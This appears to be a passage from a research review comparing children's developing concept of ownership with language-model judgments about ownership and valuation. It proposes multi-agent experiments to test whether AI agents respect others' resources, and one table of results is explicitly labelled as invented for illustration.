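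Children compete for things well before they can talk about owning them. *Children's understanding of ownership transfers* (Blake and Harris, 2009) reviews the early observations. Six-month-olds do not fight over toys, but when two of them touch the same toy, the one who had it first tends to keep it. By nine months, infants protest when another child takes something from them. By age two, they use words such as "mine" appropriately and know which objects to take if they want to upset a brother or sister. From then until about age five, most conflicts between children are about property.

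In many ways, children's disputes over toys resemble animal contests. Between 18 months and seven years, the child who starts with the toy tends to win, which is only level 2 on the six-level scale. But *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* (Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues, 2020) cites research finding that toddlers also tend to win fights over their own toys when another child is holding them. In a 1982 study by Bakeman and Brownlee, 44-month-olds who had taken a toy resisted less when its first holder tried to get it back than when a different child tried to take it, while 18-month-olds resisted both equally.

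A tester can reproduce that last comparison with three copies of one agent. The tester pauses agent A while it is using a processor and lets B take over. B's log shows that A had the processor first. Later, either A or C asks B for the processor, in the same words and with an equally urgent job. The tester records how often B gives way and how many tokens it uses to resist. If B treats A and C alike, the processor's history makes no difference to it, which counts against B having a concept of ownership. If B gives way more often to A, the tester still has to rule out that B simply expects A to be more persistent.

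Possessive speech is worth recording only alongside behaviour. A toddler who shouts "mine" is usually also holding on to something, whereas a language model may write "my directory" merely because English speakers do. The tester can list the resources an agent calls its own and compare them with the ones it defends. If the two lists are unrelated, the agent is using "my" only as a figure of speech.

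### Who had it first

In *Determining who owns what*, Friedman and Neary (2008) told three- and four-year-olds stories in which one character plays with a toy and then another does. When asked whose toy it was, the children tended to choose the first character. This resembles the first-possession rule in animals, except that the child is a bystander with nothing to gain. The task tests a small part of level 5, because the child has to name an owner who is no longer using the toy.

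Later work suggests that children do not apply the rule mechanically. In *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues found that three- to five-year-olds favoured the first user if that person had the object when the story began, but not if they were only the first to pick it up. The researchers conclude that children work out the object's history. A boy who already has a ball when the story begins probably brought it with him, so it is probably his. Children also give up the rule when they have better evidence. Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) point out that physical possession is often misleading, and they found that four-year-olds readily disregard it when told who the owner is.

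For AI agents, the object could be a dataset that A uses first and B uses second. A third agent, D, needs to change the dataset and can ask only one of them for permission. In the first set of runs, the log opens with A already using the dataset. In the second, it opens with the dataset unused in a shared folder. In the third, a note from the operator names B as the owner. The tester records whom D asks. If D reasons about the dataset's history, it should favour A in the first set, have no strong preference in the second and ask B in the third. Asking A every time would suggest a fixed habit. Asking the most recent user even when the evidence points to A, or choosing based on the agents' names, would count against D having a concept of ownership.

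### Protest on someone else's behalf

By about age three, children object when someone mistreats other people's property as well as their own. Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights*, had a puppet take an object for itself and then try to throw it away. The object belonged to the puppet, the child or a third party. Two- and three-year-olds protested frequently when the object was their own. Only the three-year-olds protested more when it belonged to a third party than when it belonged to the puppet.

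The comparison with the puppet's own object is essential because a child may dislike seeing anything thrown away. Without the comparison, an experimenter could mistake this dislike of waste for third-party enforcement (level 4).

The procedure carries over well to software. The operator gives a file of notes to each of three agents: a taker, an observer and an absent agent that cannot object for itself. The taker is a simple script, so it behaves identically in every run. Depending on the run, it moves its own file, the observer's or the absent agent's into its folder and announces that it will delete the file in one minute. The observer is working on something else and does not need the absent agent's file. The tester records whether the observer contacts the taker, alerts the operator, blocks the deletion or restores the file, and what reason it gives.

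The following invented results show how to read the data.

| Whose file the taker deletes | Observer like a two-year-old | Observer like a three-year-old | Observer that dislikes all deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taker's own | objects in 20% of runs | objects in 20% | objects in 80% |
| The observer's | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| The absent agent's | 22% | 70% | 80% |

The difference between the bottom row and the top row matters most. It is 50 percentage points for the second observer and close to zero for the other two. A difference near zero is evidence against a concept of ownership at this level, however strongly the observer defends its own file.

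Developers train many language-model agents to avoid destructive actions, so the tester should also run a version in which the taker only moves the file and never threatens to delete it. The observer's silence is also ambiguous, since it may have learned to stick to its own task. The tester could check for this by having the taker break an unrelated rule, such as posting in the wrong channel. If the observer doesn't object to that either, its silence about the absent agent's file is little evidence about ownership.

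### Restraint when the owner cannot intervene

Respect for ownership is more convincing when it requires giving something up. Kanngiesser and colleagues' experiment with chimpanzees and bonobos also had a version for four-year-olds, with 28 children in 14 pairs. Each child pushed two containers of gummy bears along a tube until the containers dropped onto trays that both children could reach. In the main condition, one child had to wait 45 seconds before collecting anything, while the other could start at once.

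The children with a head start took everything in 4 per cent of these trials, compared with 85 per cent for bonobos and 95 per cent for chimpanzees. Across all 224 trials, with and without the delay, children took something of their partner's in 32, and gave it back in 18 of those. About 60 per cent of their relevant remarks while collecting the sweets were about ownership, such as telling the other child which container was theirs, and almost none were about fairness.

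Differences in the setup make these numbers harder to compare across species. The children were in the same room as their partner and an experimenter, although she turned her back, whereas the apes were in separate rooms. Some children may have held back because they expected a complaint. The children's results are also ambiguous because each child had earned two of the four sweets, so a child who believed in equal shares would have behaved just like one who respected ownership. Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest letting children earn unequal amounts in future.

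An agent version should do this from the start. Agent A completes one subtask and earns one credit, while B completes three and earns three. All four credits go into a shared account, each labelled with its earner's name, and each would help A do its next job better. The tester then locks B out for a fixed period. A will take one credit if it respects ownership, two if it divides things equally, and all four if it considers only its own results. Taking four counts against ownership at level 3. The tester can also give A one of B's credits in a staged mistake and record whether A returns it, as the children often did.

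Pausing B would be the easiest way to keep it from interfering, but it slightly changes what the test measures. *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* (Starmans and Friedman, 2023) cites evidence that five- and six-year-olds think a person who is asleep, tied up or in a coma no longer owns things. An agent might likewise think that a paused program no longer owns things, so it is worth running the test both with B paused and with B active but locked out.

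### Gifts and thefts

A gift and a theft can both end with a second person holding the toy. To tell them apart, a child has to understand that ownership can change, but that taking a thing does not change it. Asking a child to tell them apart therefore tests level 5 more fully than asking who had a toy first.

Blake and Harris told stories about a gift and a theft to 179 children aged two to five. In the first, Jill finds a toy horse in her bedroom, wraps it up and gives it to Sarah at a birthday party. In the second, Billy brings a toy bus to the park and leaves it to get a drink of water, and John takes it. The experimenter asked whose toy it was at the end, who could take it home and whether the second child had to give it back. Both stories are needed to test whether a child distinguishes gifts from theft, because a child who always names the first holder will still get the theft right,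 and one who always names the current holder will still get the gift right.

| Age | At least five of six answers correct | Favoured the first holder in both stories | Favoured the current holder in both stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 37% | 29% | 10% |
| 4 | 42% | 15% | 11% |
| 5 | 73% | 8% | 15% |

Two-year-olds do well on theft largely because they resist all transfers. Some also said "yes" to everything, and 88 per cent of the two-year-olds said the toy had to go back in both stories. The main pattern held when Blake and Harris left out the question about returning the toy. In a second experiment, which used adult dolls with 96 other children, 64 per cent of five-year-olds met the same standard, but a third of four-year-olds favoured the current holder in both stories, letting an adult keep stolen property. Blake and Harris suggest that children this young have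 seen other children punished for taking things, but have rarely seen adults punished for it.

They conclude that children have a mature understanding of transfer by age five. This may overestimate children's understanding, because they know what usually happens at a birthday party. Noles and Keil (2019), in *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*, used stories without birthdays or presents. Of 20 children aged seven and eight, 65 per cent said that the first holder still owned something after giving it away, and 45 per cent said so even after a sale. Among nine- and ten-year-olds, 5 per cent said so in each case.

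The bias disappeared when the child took part. When an experimenter gave or sold an object to each of 18 seven- and eight-year-olds, none of them thought the experimenter still owned it. This could be because children are used to receiving things, or because the answer now favoured them. Adults' answers partly support the second explanation. In a story about a theft, 95 per cent of adults named the first holder as the owner, but only 65 per cent of another group did so when cast as the person who took the object.

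To test AI agents, a researcher can keep the final holdings the same and change only how they came about. Agent A starts with 10,000 tokens and agent B ends up with them. In the gift runs, A transfers the tokens and writes that B can keep them. In the loan runs, A writes that it will need them back after the next build. In the theft runs, B draws them from A's budget while A is offline. Agent D, which gains nothing either way, then closes the accounts and has to send the tokens to A or B. If D tracks ownership, it will send them to B after a gift and to A after a loan or theft. It counts against level 5 if D always chooses A, which reproduces the bias of the youngest children, or always chooses B, which means that it treats possession as ownership.

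The tester should then let B close the accounts. If B keeps stolen tokens more often than D lets it keep them, this does not prove that B lacks the concept of ownership, since adults are biased in their own favour too. The log should avoid words such as "steal" and "gift", because an agent could succeed by matching these words to their usual consequences.

### Making something from borrowed material

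Work can also give someone a claim to a thing. In *The effect of creative labor on property-ownership transfer*, Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood (2010) had three- and four-year-olds and adults each take part with an experimenter. The two borrowed modelling-clay objects from each other and moulded them into new ones. Participants were more likely to say that the borrower now owned the object after this creative work than after the borrower had only held it or made small changes. The effect was stronger in the preschoolers than in the adults. How long the borrower handled the clay made no difference, so the effect was not simply due to time spent.

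Some evidence of the same intuition comes from outside Europe. *The effect of labour on ownership decisions in two cultures* (Kanngiesser, Itakura and Hood, 2014) found that preschoolers in Japan who made objects themselves also assigned ownership to the creator, although adults did not.

This tests level 6, where an agent claims a resource with reasons. Agent A lends B a 200-line script. B keeps it open for an hour, corrects a few comments, or rewrites it into a different tool. The two agents must then agree on who decides which version goes into the finished program. The tester records who claims the right to decide, the reasons given, and who concedes. The tester then reverses the roles, so that A does the same work on B's script.

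Whether the agent applies the same rule when the roles are reversed matters more than which agent it says owns the script. People disagree about how much labour should count, and a model may have read software licences under which the original author keeps control, so either answer is compatible with a concept of ownership. An agent that claims the script because it did the work, but rejects the same argument when the other agent did the work, would be evidence against such a concept. An agent would also depart from the human pattern if it treated B's claim as stronger the longer B kept the file open, regardless of what B did to it.

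### What children in other societies do

If the first-possession rule were innate and developed on a fixed schedule, it should appear at roughly the same age everywhere. Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015), in *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, tested this with 112 Kikuyu children aged five to nine in rural Kenya, who have few or no personal possessions. The children watched six silent videos in which a woman plays with a ball or necklace, then passes it to a second woman, who plays with it and puts it down between them. The children then pointed to the woman they thought owned the object.

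At age five, 14 per cent of the Kikuyu children chose the first woman in at least five of the six videos. By age nine, 50 per cent did, close to the 54 per cent found among 24 German five-year-olds. Forgetting does not explain the difference, because 20 Kikuyu five-year-olds pointed to the first woman 81 per cent of the time when asked who had the object first. They did not take having it first as a sign of ownership. A tester should likewise ask an agent to recall who held what before interpreting its choices.

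The finding makes a fixed, early rule unlikely, and it fits the idea that children learn the rule partly by having things of their own to control. It is weaker evidence against innateness in general, because an inherited disposition might need experience to develop. The children were also judging strangers in a video, but they may follow the rule with their own siblings. The German result was not very strong either, because the group as a whole favoured the first woman only slightly more often than chance.

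Other grounds for ownership seem to hold more consistently across cultures. Białek, Stefanczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Ownership-attributing intuitions are cross-culturally shared*, tested 79 children of the Dani, an indigenous people of Papua, with an average age of seven. The children inferred ownership from who gives permission to use a thing, who owns the land it is on and whether people made it, but not from seeing who had it first.

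Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014), in *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, compared 176 three- and five-year-olds at seven sites in the United States, China, Brazil and Vanuatu. Two dolls fought over a toy, and the child decided whose it was. If one doll had made the toy, 84 per cent of children chose that doll. If one doll had seen the toy first and the other had grabbed it first, the children split almost evenly. The researchers had expected first contact to be the most universal principle, but each doll had been first in some way, so the story was not a fair test of that principle. Creation also had an advantage, because the doll that made the toy had handled it before the other doll did.

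The children could sometimes divide the toy in two. In China, 42 per cent did so at least once, but almost none did in Vanuatu. The researchers had expected the Vanuatu children to share the most because they came from a small, communal village. Rochat and colleagues think that these children did not dare to break something an adult had given them. An AI agent may similarly leave a resource alone in deference to the operator who supplied it, so a tester should tell the agent which actions are allowed.

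The Dani and Kikuyu results also mean that an agent can ignore first possession and still have a concept of ownership. Permission is a good alternative cue to test. Suppose D sees in a log that B asked A before using a tool, and that A agreed. Later, D needs the tool while B is using it. If D asks B, who has the tool, instead of A, who controls access to it, D has missed the cue that the Dani children used. This again tests level 5, because the agent with the right is not the one using the tool.

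### Where the comparison with children fails

Children learn about ownership through years of disputes, and the lessons are confusing. Blake and Harris cite observations of families with a two-year-old and a four-year-old, in which parents supported the first holder and the current holder about equally often. A language model reads about property before it possesses anything. According to *How two-year-olds work out who owns what* (2008), one explanation Friedman and Neary considered for the first-possession rule is that children learn it from remarks such as "It's her doll, she had it first". A model trained on human writing has probably encountered far more such remarks than any child.

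Passing a test that older children pass therefore doesn't show that a language model has the abilities children develop earlier. A five-year-old who can tell a gift from a theft has usually been defending toys for years, but a model may be able to do so without ever having defended anything. The experiment may also have been in the model's training data, because Blake and Harris printed their scripts in an appendix. New stories about unfamiliar resources reduce this problem but do not remove it. Tests in which the agent has to give something up, such as the labelled-credits test, deserve more weight than tests in which it only has to name the owner.

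Children also meet the same playmates every day and remember who took what. A language-model agent may start each run with an empty record. Before testing for restraint, a tester could have two agents meet 50 times over the same resource, keep the full record, and then compare them with agents that have just met. If restraint appears only after the 50 encounters, the agents probably learned it from dealing with each other. If they show it from the first encounter, it came from training or instructions.

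## Asking language models who owns what and what their holdings are worth

In the cheapest tests of ownership, a researcher describes a dispute to a language model and asks who owns the thing, or describes an object and asks for a price. These tests don't need a shared computer or a second agent. Asking thousands of questions costs little, and researchers can put the same ones to people. However, the model doesn't gain or lose anything by its answer.

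### Forty-two disputes

*Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Competing Ownership Attribution Task, a set of 42 short stories in which two to four parties each have some claim to the same thing. In one, A lends B a music box, and B pretends to own it and sells it to C, who pays a normal price and notices nothing wrong. In another, an employee leaves a company after years of running a social media account that promoted its products. Some stories build on questions that psychologists first put to children, such as whether someone who makes a thing from another person's material becomes its owner.

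The respondent divides 100 points among the parties, giving more points to those with a stronger claim. In China, 108 adults judged all 42 stories, as did 24 model configurations (particular models with particular settings), including recent versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen. Each configuration judged each story five times, each time in a new conversation, giving 5,040 answers without explanations.

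To compare two answers, Xiao and colleagues add up the differences between them and divide by two. Suppose one person splits 100 points for the music box among A, B and C as 80, 0 and 20, and another splits them as 50, 0 and 50. The differences are 30, 0 and 30, so the distance is 30 points, or 0.3. This is the share of the points that one person would have to move to match the other's answer. Similarity is 1 minus the average distance over all the stories.

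Average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models. A typical model therefore agrees with a person about as well as another person does. This is weaker evidence of shared judgement than it sounds, because a model can match the human average without sharing anyone's opinion. If half of all people give a disputed piano entirely to A and the other half entirely to B, two people agree completely half the time and disagree completely half the time, so their average similarity is 0.5. A model that always answers 50–50 also has a similarity of 0.5 with everybody.

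The models did tend to divide the points more evenly than people did. Xiao and colleagues scored the evenness of each answer from 0 (one party gets everything) to 1 (all parties get the same). People averaged 0.506 and models 0.788. With two parties, those scores correspond to splits of about 89 to 11 and 76 to 24.

The models' answers also varied less than people's did, and on different stories. People split into distinct groups on 14 of the stories, but the models' answers didn't split on any of those 14 and converged on a single answer in 11. In one story, a separating couple had to decide who owned a tent they had shared. One group of people gave the original buyer about half of the 100 points and another gave the buyer all of them, while the models' answers converged on 70.

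An even split could reflect a judgment that both parties own the item, or it could be a way to avoid deciding. A tester can check by following each split with a practical question, such as whether C may resell the music box without asking A. If a model gives A half the points but answers that C may sell without asking, the split is weak evidence that the model treats A as a part owner.

### Grass, iron and gold

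Three of the stories concern a person who makes something from someone else's material. In the first, A gives B a bundle of wild grass, and B spends a long time weaving it into a rabbit. People typically gave B 90 points, and models gave B 80. When the material was iron and the product a sword, people's answers fell into two groups. The larger group gave the maker 70 points and the smaller gave 14, and the models' answers were closer to the larger group's. The maker's share was lower still when the material was gold and the product a necklace. On average, people gave the maker 43 points less for the necklace than for the grass rabbit, while models gave only 21 points less.

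People seem to weigh the work against the value of the material, while models give the work a more constant weight. But the product and the craft change along with the material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the material's value. If the pattern is real, it should also appear with software. Suppose B reworks a dataset that A either collected in a few minutes or used a million tokens to produce. A person would probably give B a weaker claim in the second case, while a model might hardly distinguish the two.

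The stories on which people largely agreed are the most informative, because a model's answers to them can be compared with a common human view rather than an average of opposing views. In the table, a second number means that the respondents split into two groups.

| Story | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digs up a piece of amber, but a wave takes it before A can pick it up. B finds it later. | B | 100 | 40 or 70 |
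| A inherits a remote cottage. B thinks it abandoned, moves in and maintains it for years. | A | 89 | 45 |
| A donor gives a piano for a music class, which never takes place. | the donor | 85 | 15 or 60 |

In the cottage story, people sided firmly with the owner on paper, while the models slightly favoured the occupant. This looks like a failure to separate ownership from possession, but a difference in procedure may have contributed. The human participants were told in their instructions that owning a thing is not the same as possessing, using or looking after it. The models were asked about ownership without this reminder. Running the models again with the reminder would show how much of the gap its absence explains.

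Xiao and colleagues also compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of people's answers, using a measure on which 0 means they are identical. The average gap was smallest, at 0.23, for stories about making, growing and contributing to things. It was largest, at 0.51, for stories about transfers, such as the sale of the borrowed music box. This makes the results harder to apply to AI agents, which get most of their resources by transfer. Part of the gap could come from the number of parties, since both of the transfer stories that Xiao and colleagues print have three parties, whereas most of the 42 stories have two.

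The models also differed from people when one person owned a companion robot and another looked after it, giving the carer more than people did. They gave the robot's carer slightly more than a plant's carer, whereas people gave the plant's carer 11 points more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the robot as more alive than the plant.

All the participants were Chinese, and the stories and prompts were in Chinese. Models from Chinese developers resembled the participants somewhat more closely. Across all the stories, the ten configurations of these models had an average gap of 0.30, compared with 0.36 for the other fourteen. But the second group includes several small or older models, and without them its average falls to about 0.33. A sample of people from another country would be a better check on whether the models have absorbed one culture's rules.

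The most important limit is that the task measures judgements about other people's property. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether a model that awards the cottage to its absent owner would also leave an absent agent's files alone. On the six-level scale, the stories test part of level 5 but do not test restraint at level 3. A tester could partly remedy this by making the model one of the parties, asking each of the 42 questions once about A and B and once about "you" and B to see whether the model favours itself, as adults did in Noles and Keil's theft story.

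### Witnesses and announcements

Ownership is a socially recognised right, so it should matter whether other people recognise it. In the cottage story, the neighbours gradually come to regard the occupant as the owner. Xiao and colleagues compared stories with and without such recognition. Where others acknowledged the later holder, the models gave that person 16 points more on average, while human participants gave 4 points fewer.

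Recognition by others can still influence people's judgments. Casiraghi, Faigenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Social Validation Influences Individuals' Judgments about Ownership*, asked 359 adults, recruited through a laboratory in Buenos Aires, to settle disputes between X, who made a claim first, and Z, who came later. In one dispute, X discovers some material and Z makes something from it. In the others, Z occupies a place that X either discovered or built. The researchers varied whether Z knew about X, whether many people saw what X did, and whether X told many people about it. The table gives the percentage who decided in favour of X.

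| Dispute | Z did not know → Z knew | No witnesses → many witnesses | X told nobody → X told many |
|---|---|---|---|
| X discovers material, Z makes something from it | 9 → 28 | 2 → 25 | 0 → 8 |
| X discovers a place, Z occupies it | 24 → 69 | 18 → 46 | 20 → 29 |
| X builds a place, Z occupies it | 87 → 100 | 89 → 88 | 82 → 89 |

Whether Z knew about X made the largest difference. Witnesses also strengthened X's claim, except where X had built the place and nearly everyone already sided with X. The witnesses could not have warned Z off, because the versions with witnesses or announcements stated that Z knew nothing about X.

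It is fairly clear that announcing a claim strengthens it less than having witnesses does. Casiraghi and colleagues conclude that merely announcing a claim does not strengthen it, but their data are less decisive. Support for X rose by 7 to 9 points in all three disputes, and with only about 50 people judging each version, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

Both results would make sense if people let recognition support an existing claim but not override one. The witnesses in Buenos Aires backed the person who came first, while the neighbours in the cottage story backed the one who came second. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different stories, countries and ways of answering.

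The difference between witnessed use and announced ownership matters more for software agents than for people, because an agent can announce a thousand claims in a second. Suppose that A starts using an unclaimed dataset and B, without knowing this, builds an index from it. In one set of runs, the logs of three other agents record A's work as it happens. In another set, A posts a message saying that the dataset is its own. Another agent, D, then decides who controls the index. If D gives the message as much weight as the logs, it departs from the human pattern and gives every agent a reason to claim as much as it can.

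### Selling prices and buying prices

Asking respondents to price something is more personal than asking them to judge a dispute between strangers, because the question concerns something they have or could have. Economists compare the lowest price an owner would accept for an item with the highest price a non-owner would pay for it. Owners show an endowment effect if they consistently ask for more than non-owners offer.

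In the best-known experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to randomly chosen students in a class, so the owners were not simply people who liked mugs. The owners wanted about $7 to sell their mugs, and students without mugs offered about $3. A third group could choose between a mug and money, and they also valued the mug at about $3. These choosers faced the same outcomes as the sellers, a mug or cash, and the only difference was that the sellers already had the mug.

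Another version of the experiment uses no prices. The experimenter gives half the participants a mug and the other half a pen, then offers everyone the chance to swap. Most keep what they have, although about half should want to swap, because chance will have given about half of them the item they like less.

The usual explanation is loss aversion: losing something feels worse than gaining it feels good. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested this in 2009 by asking people who already had one mug how much they would pay for a second. They offered about as much as other owners demanded for selling theirs. These buyers were not giving up a mug, so ownership itself seems to make mugs more attractive. Other researchers think that sellers value goods by their market price, while buyers value them by their own taste. Jason Shogren and colleagues found little evidence of the effect for goods that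 people can easily replace. Tests that give AI agents tokens may therefore fail to show the effect, because tokens are very easy to replace.

Some apes and monkeys also prefer to keep what they hold. Chimpanzees do so more with food than with other objects, which suggests that the effect has evolutionary roots. In 2014, Coren Apicella and colleagues tested the effect among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, by giving participants one of two similar items and offering to exchange it for the other. Participants in areas with more exposure to markets tended to keep what they had, but those in isolated areas did not, which complicates the evolutionary explanation.

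These findings also show that the endowment effect is only loosely connected to ownership. Chimpanzees show the effect but often take a partner's food. The isolated Hadza don't show it, yet few people would conclude that they lack a concept of ownership. A high selling price is therefore evidence only for level 2 on the scale, and a low one is not evidence against the higher levels.

### Prices from language models

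In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The model usually avoided questions about money, so they wrote a story without prices. It had to take the perspective of a coin collector who found an extremely rare coin two years ago and has just found the only other one. The coins are indistinguishable, and the collector has agreed to give one to a museum. The model kept the older find in 37 of 40 runs, and 34 of 40 people made the same choice.

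Suri and colleagues call this an endowment effect, but the collector owns both coins when making the choice, so the story tests whether a longer history of possession makes a thing more valuable. It also encourages a sentimental answer, and the model's most common reason was that the older coin had "sentimental value". A model could easily have learned this idea from what people write about keepsakes.

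Tests that ask for prices have not found the human pattern. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests per bias, all based on decisions that managers make. For the endowment effect, the model stated the least it would accept for an asset that it owned and, separately, the most it would pay for the same asset. It answered in steps of ten on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The score is

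(selling price − buying price) / the larger of the two

so a selling price of 50 and a buying price of 40 give a score of 0.2. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, scored 0.06. When the researchers ranked the 30 biases by their average score across all the models, the endowment effect came 27th.

GPT-4o scored 0.62 for loss aversion in the same study, so it should have shown an endowment effect if loss aversion were enough to produce one. It also leaned towards change, scoring −0.43 for status-quo bias (the tendency to prefer things as they are), which suggests that it had no general inclination to keep what it had.

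Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the reverse of the human effect. They had models price about seven small goods, such as a plain white mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In the selling version, the model had just been given the item and stated the minimum price it would accept. In the buying version, it did not own the item and stated the maximum it would pay. Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, gave an average price of $5.17 as a seller and $7.89 as a buyer. The other models they tested, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, also priced goods lower as sellers.

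The models may have taken selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted, which could lower their prices a little but does not explain the gap. Tak and colleagues tested this with two more versions of the selling question. Qwen3-4B asked for $3.84 when it had bought the item and now wanted to be rid of it, and $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy. Even the higher price is far below $7.89.

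Tak and colleagues suggest that models name a fair price instead of holding out for a good one because developers train them to be so helpful. This is plausible, and it would explain low selling prices better than an absence of loss aversion would. Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion when offered coin-flip bets, but an agent without loss aversion should name the same price as a buyer and as a seller, not a lower one as a seller. Alternatively, the models may have estimated what people normally pay. A mug costs perhaps $8 in a shop, and someone who got one for nothing can sell it for $5 and still make money. The words "minimum" and "maximum" may also have lowered the selling price and raised the buying price. Experiments with people have the same wording problem, but people usually have a real mug in front of them.

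Auctions offer a test in which the model does more than state a price. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had models bid in sealed auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, but the models bid 2.67 too little on average. When the models received some money at the start and the prompt described any payment as a deduction from it, the shortfall grew to 3.40. The paper treats this as the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. However, the models owned the money and not the item, and a bidder reluctant to part with money will also bid less, so the result is compatible with an endowment effect for cash.

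Simulated trading results hint that a holding's history can affect what a model does with it. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that trading agents were more likely to sell an asset if its price had risen since they bought it, even after controlling for the agents' price expectations. Economists call this tendency the disposition effect when people show it. A purely forward-looking trader would ignore the purchase price. Yet Malberg and colleagues found a strong tendency in the opposite direction when they asked models which of two assets they would rather sell. Because the first study observed a series of trades and the second asked a single question, the conflicting results are another reason not to treat a model's stated preference as a guide to its behavior.

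### Why the results differ

No two of these studies used the same prompts, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

| Study | What the model owns | What it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Two rare coins, as a collector | Which coin to give away | Keeps the one it has had longer |
| Malberg and colleagues | A business asset, as a manager | A selling price and a buying price, in per cent | Almost no difference for GPT-4o |
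| Tak and colleagues | A small household item | A selling price and a buying price, in dollars | Asks less as a seller than it offers as a buyer |
| *Engineering Simplicity* | Some money | How much to bid | Bids less than without the money |

The role probably matters a lot. A collector has a reason to become attached to a coin, whereas a manager is supposed to be businesslike about an asset. If a prompt supplies a character who treasures things, the model can act the part without valuing anything itself. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, went further and had a model play a member of the Aché, a people of Paraguay who traditionally live by hunting and gathering. The simulated villager refused to swap a guava for palm pith. This was a single demonstration that didn't test the reverse case, in which the villager starts with the palm pith, so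 the character may have preferred guavas.

Models also differ widely in the prices they name. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money they would accept for putting up with various inconveniences. For a moderately painful stimulus, four of them began to accept at between €1 and €5, GPT-4o began at almost €150, and Mixtral refused at any price. One model's selling price can therefore be meaningfully compared only with the same model's buying price.

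A model's buying and selling prices should come from separate conversations. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing sums of money. When the models could refer to other ratings, their ratings became roughly proportional to the sums. A model that has just named a buying price may similarly calculate its selling price from it. The paper also found that the models' stated feelings were not fully tied to their choices, so a model that says it is attached to a coin may not give up anything to keep it.

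The choosers in the mug experiment suggest a better test for AI agents. Suppose an hour on a fast processor would save an agent 3,000 tokens of work. In the first set of runs, the agent already has the hour, and the tester offers to trade various amounts of tokens for it. In the second, the agent doesn't have the hour and chooses between receiving it and receiving the same amounts of tokens. In both sets, the agent ends up with either the hour or the tokens, so it should switch to tokens at about 3,000. If it demands 4,000 when it already has the hour, possession has added 1,000 tokens to the value it places on the hour.

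This design avoids the words "minimum" and "maximum" and gives the choice real consequences for the agent's work. An automatic exchange should make the offers, so that the agent has no buyer to please. The tester can then replace the exchange with a human user to test whether helpfulness explains the result. If the selling price falls, the agent was probably being polite to the user. Morewedge's second mug is also easy to copy by letting an agent that already has one hour bid for another, as long as the second hour would save it as much work as the first.

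### Earned and unearned money

To test whether an agent thinks it deserves what it has, which a price does not show, a tester can keep the amount constant and vary how the agent got it. Economists do this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. People who worked for the money usually give away less of it than people who got it by luck.

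In most versions of the game for language models, the players aren't described as having earned the money. A typical prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model to divide $100 between itself and another player, with no explanation of how it got the money. González Bonorino and colleagues likewise gave their simulated villagers about a day's wage that they hadn't worked for. When they ran the game on ChatGPT without giving it a character to play, it was consistently generous. This generosity is weak evidence about entitlement, because neither player had a better claim to the money.

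No one appears to have published a sharing game that gives language models earned money in some runs and unearned money in others, though it would be a fairly small step from existing work. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes a 2007 experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues in which people first produced the money they would later divide. Each person's output depended partly on effort and partly on talent, which they could not control. This makes it possible to distinguish three ideas of fairness. A strict egalitarian divides everything equally. A liberal egalitarian rewards effort but not talent. A third view is that each person should keep exactly what they produced.

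An operator can recreate this with two agents. Agent A completes six subtasks and agent B completes two equally difficult ones. The operator sets the pay rates at random, and in this case A earns 10 credits per subtask and B earns 20. A then divides the total of 100 credits, of which it produced 60 and B produced 40.

| A's rule | A keeps | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Reward the work done | 75 | 25 |
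| Each keeps what it produced | 60 | 40 |
| Take everything | 100 | 0 |

In a second set of runs, nobody does any work, and the operator randomly gives 60 credits to A and 40 to B before A divides them. With the reasons for unequal shares gone, an agent that kept 60 or 75 because it had earned them should move towards an equal split. If it still keeps 60, it is following the operator's allotment, which may be a sign that it respects ownership but not that it has a sense of having earned anything. The labelled-credits test could use the same comparison, since its credits always went to the agent that had earned them.

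The tester should also let B divide the credits, and then let an agent D, which receives none, divide them. D's division shows which rule the model treats as fair when it has nothing to gain. Of the three fairness rules, rewarding work gives A the most credits, and equal shares give B the most. If the same model argues for rewarding work when it is A and for equal shares when it is B, it is choosing whichever reason gets it more credits. If it gives A 75 credits and B 25 in all three positions, it is applying a rule about who deserves what, even though as B it gets 25 fewer credits than it would from an equal split.

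## Watching agents learn from scratch in simulated worlds

A language model that leaves another agent's tokens alone may be following something it read. An agent trained only by reward has no text to draw on, so if it ends up guarding a patch of ground, the cause must lie in the rules of its simulated world, its rewards or the other agents in it. Researchers design these worlds and can easily build possession into them, so the comparison has to distinguish the parts of the behaviour that the designers supplied from the parts that the agents worked out.

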